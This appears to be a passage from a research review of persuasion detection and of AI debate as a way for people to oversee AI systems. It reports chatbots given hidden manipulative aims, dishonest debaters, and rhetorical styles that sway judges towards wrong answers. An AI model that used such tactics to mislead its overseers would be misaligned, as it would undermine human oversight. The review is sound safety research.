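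*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reported better results. The researchers showed 284 British women ten adverts for beauty products. Five targeted extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five targeted introverts. Participants judged whether each advert targeted their own personality type. Beforehand, some filled in a short questionnaire about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people, while the rest answered questions about their attitude to technology.

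The first group judged 90% of the adverts correctly, and the second 64%. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, d′ would be about 2.6 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. The researchers confirmed the improvement with a measure that does not depend on how readily people say yes, so the training did more than raise suspicion.

In a second experiment with 544 people, those who filled in the extraversion questionnaire without getting feedback were right 83% of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as those who read an irrelevant description. People apparently needed to think about their own personality, and just knowing what the advertisers were targeting did not help.

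But the task was easier than noticing an optimized argument. Participants already knew that every advert targeted a personality type, and only had to decide whether it was theirs. The training mostly taught them about their own personalities. Knowing that they are an extravert would do little to help someone reading a one-sided article about nuclear power, because the article leaves out the same facts for every reader.

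Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not test whether people who recognised a targeted advert resisted it. In Carrella and colleagues' study, a popup told people that an advert was targeted, and their ratings of it hardly fell. Some people may be happy to see adverts that suit them.

### Playing the part of an AI model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how AI models work by having them act as one. Their interactive tutorial, LLMimic, has participants predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and then choose the responses that would earn the highest reward. Participants also see how a model can learn stereotypes and use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

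The 274 participants either completed the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to an AI model that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels as "featured".

People who completed the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the model than people in the video group. If half of the video group had gone along, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust does not seem to explain the difference.

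The tutorial group gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which could mean they had just become more cautious. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgment in the amounts people paid. Those who gave to the charity averaged $71.81 in the tutorial group and $62.54 in the video group. Those who paid the model with no cause averaged $43.18 and $60.82. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused. It may have put off the less enthusiastic donors, which would raise the charity average without making anyone more generous.

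### Software that detects persuasion

Software could check every message for persuasion without tiring or being swayed by flattery. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models detect persuasion in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* They started with persuasive texts written by people, including news articles, diplomats' posts and online debates. AI models then paraphrased these texts, rewrote them to be more forceful or more subtle, or wrote new ones from a short summary. The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four AI models, now well out of date, tried to tell the persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones.

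The table shows how their average performance on the English texts compared with their performance on the human originals.

| Type of AI text | Change in detection score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased | −0.7% |
| More forceful | +5.3% |
| Written from a summary | +9.8% |
| More subtle | −20.4% |

AI-written persuasion was therefore not generally harder to detect than human persuasion. Without instructions to be subtle, the models tended to write more obvious persuasion. A single instruction to make it "more subtle and harder to detect" removed this tendency. The same pattern held in the other five languages.

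The detection score, F1, combines the share of persuasive texts that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Like a hit rate, it can overstate the ability of a detector that flags too many texts. When half the texts are persuasive, a program that flags everything scores 0.67 out of 1. All the AI-written texts were persuasive, so the non-persuasive texts must have been written by humans. Some detectors may have partly recognised AI writing instead of persuasion, which would make the unsubtle AI texts look easier to detect than they were.

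Modzelewski and colleagues checked that a sample of the texts contained persuasion but did not measure whether they changed readers' minds. The subtle versions may have been less persuasive, as the book-selling chatbot was when it had to hide its aim.

### Predicting influence instead of spotting tactics

A text's effect on people matters more for protecting them than whether it contains persuasive language. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. Participants asked for everyday advice about things like investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

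The researchers then ran several existing tests for manipulation and deception on the conversations. Most of the results barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14. This agrees with the Google DeepMind finding that manipulative cues do not consistently predict influence. A detector could identify every such cue correctly and still fail to pick out the conversations that influenced people most.

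AI models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the belief change directly. The models read the conversation and the person's starting rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Information about the person's background and personality did not consistently improve their predictions.

These correlations make the predictions sound more useful than they are. The best model's typical error was 20 points, while predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22, the standard deviation of the belief changes. Some of the models' success may also have come from the starting rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

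Newer models may predict belief change much better, which would let a company check its chatbot for influence that users don't report. But persuaders could use the same predictions. In the 2025 political experiments, the system that picked the most persuasive replies worked by predicting opinion change.

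## Why might debate work even if judges cannot spot persuasion?

Someone who judges a debate between two AI systems knows from the start that both are trying to persuade, so they don't have to detect it. They only have to compare two optimized arguments and pick the answer that holds up better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a method of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

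The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of the same one, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system made the most useful true statements.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

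Irving and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards it, until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. Switching to Hawaii would also lose, because it would mean giving up on Alaska.

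The judge hadn't thought of the passport problem or its solution. Each debater raised the fact that helped their own side, so the judge never had to ask what either side was leaving out, which people rarely do without a prompt. The debaters still left out nearly everything else about the two places. Irving and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if both debaters are strong, because each will have picked the line of argument most likely to win. They compare debate to the board game Go, where a beginner can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and make a good guess at who is better without understanding the moves.

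The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who defends a false answer will usually lose to one who attacks it, and training will favour true answers. Developers could then skip the debates and ask the trained system questions directly, because it would have learned to give answers that survive a debate.

### How a short debate can expose a lie

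Another of the paper's examples, counting prime numbers, shows how refuting a lie can take far less work than finding the truth. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 170. Its opponent makes it give separate counts for the numbers up to 500 and for the rest, and it answers 95 and 75. The 95 is right, but the second count should be 73, so the opponent challenges it and the debater has to split that range too. The two counts must add up to the total being challenged, so at least one of them is always wrong. After about ten splits, the two sides are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

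Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, the same approach can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program and assume that the debaters play perfectly. A judge who hears from only one system can settle problems in NP, where a right answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Mathematicians believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

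The proof favors debate because it assumes a judge chosen to suit each problem, while people bring the same abilities and prejudices to every question. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that such guarantees at first covered only limited classes of problems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE result that people could supervise systems this powerful, and argues that the theory should focus on learning instead.

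### A judge that takes selected evidence at face value

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge had the same weakness that makes people easy to mislead with selective evidence. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It had learned from randomly chosen pixels and was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random ones.

In the debates, two other programs could see the whole digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. They couldn't fake a pixel, but they could choose those that helped their case, and the judge did not adjust for this. The true answer won for 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers tried all nine false digits on each image and counted it as a loss if any of them won. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, its accuracy was 48.2%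 with unbiased evidence and 85.2% with debate. The judge was therefore much more accurate when two biased sources chose the evidence than when the evidence was unbiased.

Much of the benefit came from making the dishonest program commit to one false digit at the start. When it could wait and exploit any mistake the judge made, the true answer won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. An opponent can also expose an omission only if the rules let it point to what is missing. Most of the successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

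Pixels are an easy case because they cannot be false and the judge can always read them. Debaters who use words can make claims the judge cannot check.

### Putting numbers on the assumption

An invented model makes the assumption more exact. It is only an illustration, not a finding about real judges:

P(correct) = σ(t + s_true − s_false)

P(correct) is the chance that the judge picks the right answer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The advantage of arguing for the truth is t, and s_true and s_false are the skills of the debaters arguing for the true and false answers. If t = 1 and the debaters are equally skilled, their skills cancel out and the judge has a 73% chance of being right, however good the debaters are.

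Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The two sides' persuasive skills don't cancel out there. Suppose the assigned answer is right half the time, and the side with no advocate has a skill of 0.

| Skill | Debate between equals | Lone consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 73% | 52% |

When the consultant's skill is 2, the judge is right 95% of the time if the consultant defends the right answer but only 27% of the time if it defends the wrong one, for an average of 61%. The judge is no worse at weighing arguments than before, since t is still 1, but the consultant's skill has more effect on the judge's answer.

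The quiz in which people took advice from a human or from Claude fits this model quite well. Its average scores imply a t of about 0.9 with either adviser, and a skill of about 0.4 for the humans and 0.7 for Claude. But with those values, the model predicts that people would score about 70% after a debate between two copies of Claude, which is what they scored with no advice. If t stays fixed, debate protects judges from skilled persuaders but doesn't make them better informed.

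The exchange can do more than that only if it raises t, by bringing out flaws that the judge would have missed. In the debate about primes, for example, a judge who has no idea how many primes there are can still settle the dispute with certainty. There is some sign of this with human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made people more accurate, while a lone consultant did not (accuracy was 51.25% before and 48.75% after).

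The model also shows how debate could fail.

| Change, starting from t = 1 and equal skill | Judge is right |
|---|---|
| False side is more skilled by 1 | 50% |
| False side is more skilled by 2 | 27% |
| One debater is more skilled by 2, and chance decides its side | 61% |
| False side has an advantage in style worth 0.5 | 62% |
| t falls to 0.2 because the arguments are complex | 55% |

Irving and colleagues accept that the debaters need to be about equally strong, and they suggest using two copies of the same system. That removes most of the difference in skill, though speaking first or last could still be an advantage. Using copies doesn't help if the false answer has an advantage of its own, such as being simpler, more exciting, or already believed by the judge. Irving and colleagues especially worry about judges' existing beliefs, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they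 agree with its conclusion.

The value of t could also depend on the debaters. If complexity makes lies harder to refute, a dishonest debater has a reason to make complicated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an "obfuscated arguments" problem of this kind, in which the honest side can find no short rebuttal. Even without this problem, t may not be large. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater rewarded for convincing an AI judge of the truth improved only slowly.

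### Does it work in court?

Courts have long relied on a similar assumption. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that trial judges should keep unreliable science away from juries. The justices argued that cross-examination and opposing experts would help limit the damage from any that got through. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews three decades of research on whether these safeguards work.

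Kovera and colleagues varied the quality of the research behind an expert's testimony, which let them separate discernment from general suspicion. Trial judges were as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one. Whatever the study's quality, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude it, and they planned to challenge the methods of the sound study as often as those of the flawed ones. Mock jurors missed much the same flaws, although they can notice simple ones, such as a missing control group, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

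Cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group, but not with a study that failed to measure what it claimed to or a psychological test that gave unreliable results. Opposing experts did worse. In experiments by Levett and Kovera, hearing a second expert made jurors doubt both without making their decisions better informed, much as *Bad News* mostly made its players more suspicious. The exception was an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why they undermined the other expert's conclusions.

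General suspicion matters less in debate than in court. A juror who doubts both experts may ignore the science altogether, but a debate judge has to choose a side, and doubting both equally doesn't favour either. The bigger problem is that the jurors hadn't learned which evidence was weak.

The lawyers' failure is probably the easier one for AI to fix. They couldn't refute bad science because they didn't recognise it, and an AI debater that knows the subject might recognise it. But in the cross-examination experiments, the lawyer did know what was wrong, and jurors still missed the subtler flaws. In the model's terms, t was close to zero for those flaws, so a more knowledgeable opponent would also have to explain them better.

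Irving and colleagues point out that, unlike in a trial, nobody in their debates has to defend a false answer, since both debaters can choose the true one. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, but a human audience may still believe the opponent's more emotional points after a weaker one is refuted. They suggest telling judges explicitly how to treat such cases, but jurors also receive instructions, and how well debate judges would follow theirs is an open question.

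### Rivals who have to give reasons

Some economists are more optimistic about competition. Milgrom and Roberts argued in 1986 that even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach a fully informed decision if the rival parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested competition between experts in a setting quite close to AI debate. Students had a minute to solve each maths problem, choosing between two possible answers and earning 50 cents if they were right or losing 50 cents if they were wrong. Two other participants, who had seen the correct answer, gave advice. One made money when the students were right and the other when they were wrong. The students knew this, but not which adviser was which. The experiment had 324 participants.

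When the advisers could only name an answer, their advice did not reliably help. In other rounds, they had to give reasons, and each could respond to the other up to three times. The adviser who profited from mistakes lied every time in these rounds, so the students always saw one true answer and one false one. Yet they were an estimated 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students who worked alone.

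That figure probably overstates the benefit. The students' earnings rose by only about 13 cents per problem, while turning 44 of every 100 answers from wrong to right would have added 44 cents. This may be partly because Boudreau and McCubbins counted blank answers as incorrect, although students lost no money for them, so some of the gain could have come from students attempting problems they would otherwise have skipped. Still, both measures improved significantly, and the students had only the reasons they were given to help them decide whom to believe.

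Fining the advisers $1 for each lie worked about as well as letting them argue. But only someone who knows the right answer can impose that fine, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the answer.

In a second analysis of these experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), students with higher and lower maths scores both improved when they heard reasons, so the weaker students could use the reasons too. The paper also reports that hearing reasons closed the gap between the two groups, but its estimates don't really support this. The stronger students earned about 7 cents more per problem both when everyone worked alone and when the advisers exchanged reasons for free, though the second estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant. Even after reading the exchange, students still did much worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

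Students who couldn't solve a school maths problem can often still check a step of the solution, so a good reason can settle it. Jurors had no similar way to check whether a psychological test measured the right thing. This suggests that opposition helps most when the dispute comes down to something the judge can verify, such as a pixel or a single prime number.

### Why the judges need studying

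In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue that whether people can judge debates well enough is a question for psychology as much as computer science. They expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who give up a prejudice when someone points it out will reach better conclusions than they could alone, but if they welcome arguments that confirm the prejudice, the debaters will learn to supply them. There may therefore be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes things worse, though Irving and Askell call this only an intuition and don't know which side people are on.

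Experiments with AI judges offer slight support for a threshold in judge ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two systems work through their disagreement together. The cooperative format was 6.3% better on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger groups. These results came from one pair of systems, and the weakest judges may have done better only because the cooperative transcripts were simpler.

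Using several judges also amplifies their abilities. If 11 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 25%. These figures assume that the judges don't share the same prejudices. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as earlier research identified unusually good forecasters and showed that training improves forecasting.

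One proposal is to start with debates in which people act as both debaters and the judge, on questions where the researchers know the answer and the judge doesn't. These experiments should test whether honesty is the winning strategy, which is different from whether honest people usually win. Scientists and other experts have little practice at building a misleading case, so an honest expert might beat an unskilled liar, and that result wouldn't show how a skilled liar would do. Human liars may also hesitate or need extra time to invent details, while an AI system might not.

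Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the judge, a layperson who was present throughout, picked the lying expert. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never corrected the mistake because they couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions.

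## Do human judges of AI debates follow truth or presentation?

The first larger experiments on debate tested whether hearing a case for each answer helps people who have little time to find the answer themselves. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, using short quotations as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the whole story in front of them. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, and these judges did no better than the rest.

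The writers had not responded to each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the flaws in them. A second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 of the better judges up to five minutes. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw only the quotations and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could be due to chance.

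These judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. The debaters, mostly from a university debating team, could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which only one person argues. When GPT-4 argued instead, the two formats worked about equally well.

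In about half of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancy, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them. In a debate, the opponent has a good reason to quote that evidence.

Michael and colleagues also read the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. They blamed rhetoric and style in only 8% of them, and in 38% they blamed the judge for missing a clear argument. But a transcript doesn't show what the judge would have decided if the winning debater had written more plainly. That would require an experiment that changes the style and keeps the evidence the same.

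### The same evidence in a different style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. One AI debater accuses the real thief, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses an innocent colonel with large coat pockets. Each debater sets out the facts, makes its case and rebuts the other's. They can interpret the evidence differently but can't invent any. Each judge read one debate without seeing the story, chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit, and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right.

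The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. Half the time, the rewritten side was the one accusing the culprit.

| Style | What the rewritten side did | Shift in verdicts towards it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts from its opening | 9.2 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of argument, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 |
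| Jargon | Used legal or technical-sounding language | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 |
| All four together | | 8.6 |

The experiment had 369 judges, 72 of whom read a plain debate. The first speaker won 66.9% of the verdicts when it used one of the styles and 49.7% when its opponent did. The overall shift is half this gap, or 8.6 points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. By a rough calculation from the published figures, judges were right about 60% of the time when the side with the right answer used a style and about 43% when the other side did.

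No single style had a statistically significant effect. Only 72 to 76 judges read each one, so the experiment can't show which styles work best. Verbosity had the largest effect, but the wordier side also gave a second reason and more supporting facts, which might sway a sensible judge. The other three styles still moved verdicts by an average of about 8 points, so the extra evidence probably doesn't explain the whole result.

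The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that seemed likely to sway judges. Six AI models judged each one, and it passed if at least one model switched to the side using the style and none switched away from it. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rewrites selected for their influence, not of jargon or long-windedness in general. This selection means the rewrites were optimized to persuade, and perhaps makes them closer to what training would produce. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might well find more effective styles than six AI models can pick out.

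The researchers left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the style by telling the judge that a dilemma was false or that the jargon added nothing. Supporters of debate expect opponents to make such objections. The experiment therefore shows how much a style can sway judges when nobody challenges it, which may be more than it would in a live debate.

The evidence also gave judges very little to go on. In the plain debates they were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. This was partly by design, because Liu and colleagues made the innocent suspect the character that readers of the original story had suspected most. Small differences in presentation can sway people when the evidence leaves them undecided, so the same styles may matter less when one side clearly has the better case.

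### Noticing the style

After giving their verdicts, judges rated how noticeable any biased debating had been. Of those who read a rewritten debate, 55.2% reported noticing at least some, compared with 48.6% of those who read a plain one. This gives a d′ of about 0.17, lower than the 0.24 for detecting lies, and the true value could easily be zero.

Only 30% of judges correctly named the side that was using a style, and 11% also identified which style it was. Verbosity was the easiest to identify. Of the 25 judges who noticed which side was being wordy, 15 chose the right description. For the other three styles, 18 out of 63 did, hardly better than picking one of the four descriptions at random. The wording of the descriptions may partly explain this. The one for fallacies was "Uses one selected reasoning shortcut as a recurring reasoning pattern", and someone who had spotted a false dilemma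 might not realise that this described it.

Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it in 48% of cases, compared with 63% for everyone else. Perhaps they noticed the style and discounted it. But they were asked about bias after giving their verdicts, and a person who has just rejected one side's case may be more likely to call that side biased. Asking about bias first would solve this problem but prompt judges to look for bias, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

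Noticing the style didn't make judges more accurate, even if it helped them resist it. Judges who identified which side used the style were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. The styles supported the right answer as often as the wrong one, so discounting them did about as much harm as good. Discounting them would improve accuracy only if the side with the wrong answer used them more often. Judges who said they were familiar with a style sided with it as often as those who were not. Judges who were very confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time.

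### Who speaks first, and what judges look at

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but it could come from the stories themselves, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the accuser spoke first in the two easiest stories.

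It is still plausible that the order of the arguments affects judges, though the direction of the effect is unsettled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites earlier evidence that the second speaker has an advantage. In its experiment, both debaters wrote each round at the same time and the arguments were presented in both orders, a simple precaution that other experiments could copy.

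Judges who said they had relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But nearly all of this difference comes from the story of the stolen necklace, where marks in the carpet pointed to the thief. There, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 others, many of whom suspected the colonel because of his pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Judges who relied on physical evidence were also no less swayed by style. They sided with the rewritten argument 69% of the time, compared with 62% among all the judges who gave reasons.

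### Debates that made people more accurate

Unlike the detective debates, *Humans Correct Their Judgments* measured what judges thought beforehand. It used questions on ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. For one question, people had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then gave up. They chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The paper covers 507 people in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who talked to a single consultant.

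Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it slightly. But 57.6% is not significantly better than guessing, and the debate group happened to start about 10 points below the consultancy group. The better evidence is which people changed their minds, and a second study allows the same comparison.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources, and judges could question them. Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over the same number of consultancies, in which a single AI argued for one side, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

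The table shows how often people gave up their first answer, calculated from the published results of both studies.

| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, lone consultant | 44% | 41% |
| Technology, debate | 11% | 35% |
| COVID-19, lone consultant | 31% | 46% |
| COVID-19, debate | 15% | 45% |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than a consultant did, but far fewer people abandoned right answers after a debate. This makes sense because people who are already right lose the most from hearing only the case against their answer, and in a debate the rival debater defends it. In the COVID-19 study, this advantage was larger among mainstream judges than among sceptics. Mainstream judges abandoned right answers 13% of the time with debate and 36% with a consultant, compared with 17% and 25% for sceptics.

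Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the technology experiment, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

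### Judges who start out wrong

Michael and colleagues could not test whether debate overcomes existing beliefs, because their judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for mainstream judges and sceptics alike. The larger figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges in the paper's summary is the gap between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and about half of that gap arises because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

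The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the others, at 62.0% against 64.2%, so their general outlook did little to reduce their accuracy on these claims. The technology questions were a harder test, because the wrong general belief made the wrong answer more attractive. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find it hard to believe that a government banned supersonic passenger flights. Among the 45 people in the debate group who started with such a belief, accuracy rose substantially, from 20% to 44%, but remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

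Judges seem least likely to correct the mistakes they are most confident in. In the COVID-19 debates, they corrected 62% of their low-confidence mistakes but only 33% of their high-confidence ones. Judges who heard from a single consultant instead of a debate corrected 42% of their high-confidence mistakes, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

### Swayed by style, yet more accurate

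Judges can respond to style and evidence at the same time. If style helps both sides equally often, its effects largely cancel out over many debates, while the evidence can still make correct verdicts more likely. This cancelling occurred in the detective debates, where the styles changed many individual verdicts but judges were right 51% of the time with or without them.

How much this matters for debate depends on which side uses the style. In the detective experiment, using a style multiplied a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. The table applies that figure to the two studies in which debate helped. This is a rough illustration, since nobody knows whether the effect would be the same on other subjects.

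| | Technology | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the debate | 41% | 63% |
| Accuracy after the debate | 58% | 70% |
| If each side used the style equally often | 57% | 70% |
| If only the wrong side used it | 49% | 62% |

If both sides used the style equally, it would barely reduce the judges' accuracy. If only the side with the wrong answer used it, the technology judges would keep about half of their improvement, and the COVID-19 judges would end up slightly less accurate than before the debate.

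Neither study tested debate under this kind of pressure. In the COVID-19 debates, both sides mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or win sympathy. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, so their experiment can't show whether debaters with weak evidence would turn to style more often than those with strong evidence. That seems likely, because debaters with better evidence have other ways to win.

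### More than one judge

Panels are one possible defence against individual judges' errors. In the technology experiments, researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Across these experiments, people were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such judges voted independently, the majority would be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the panels achieved.

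In another of the experiments, small groups discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident judges are right more often. This was true in the technology experiments, where judgments with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74% of the time. In the detective debates, the most confident judges did no better than chance and were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the rewritten argument.

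Voting wouldn't help either if only the side with the wrong answer used a persuasive style. By the rough estimate above, each technology judge would then be right 49% of the time, and a panel of three would be right 48% of the time.

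## What happens to debate when the debaters get better at winning?

Training debaters to win rewards whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. In the simple model of judging described earlier, equal gains in skill cancel out, and the judge's accuracy depends on t, the advantage of arguing for the right answer. Better debaters will make the judge more accurate if t rises with their skill, for instance because they find stronger evidence, and less accurate if t falls because they mostly find new ways to confuse people.

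The first encouraging evidence came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like Michael and colleagues, they used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read, but AI models did all the debating. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write several versions of each argument and had a second model pick the most convincing one. The second model hadn't seen the story either, so it couldn't directly favour the truth.

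The table shows how often judges were right when the AI models wrote 16 versions of each argument.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Lone consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Debaters of every strength won more often when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In the model, t rose with skill. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants had the most room to improve at defending wrong answers, because their developers had trained them to be honest and they started out bad at defending such answers.

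The advantage depended heavily on quotations. As in Michael and colleagues' debates, software marked the genuine ones, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations and made up fewer. The AI judge was less accurate when it saw the arguments without the quotations, and most accurate when it saw the quotations alone, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to know.

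*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a small model to win debates about the same kind of story. The AI judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the debater came to quote almost twice as many words in its speeches. Training a consultant to win did not make the judge more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

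Refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy, although Irving and colleagues had expected it to contribute much. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit came from reading both cases.

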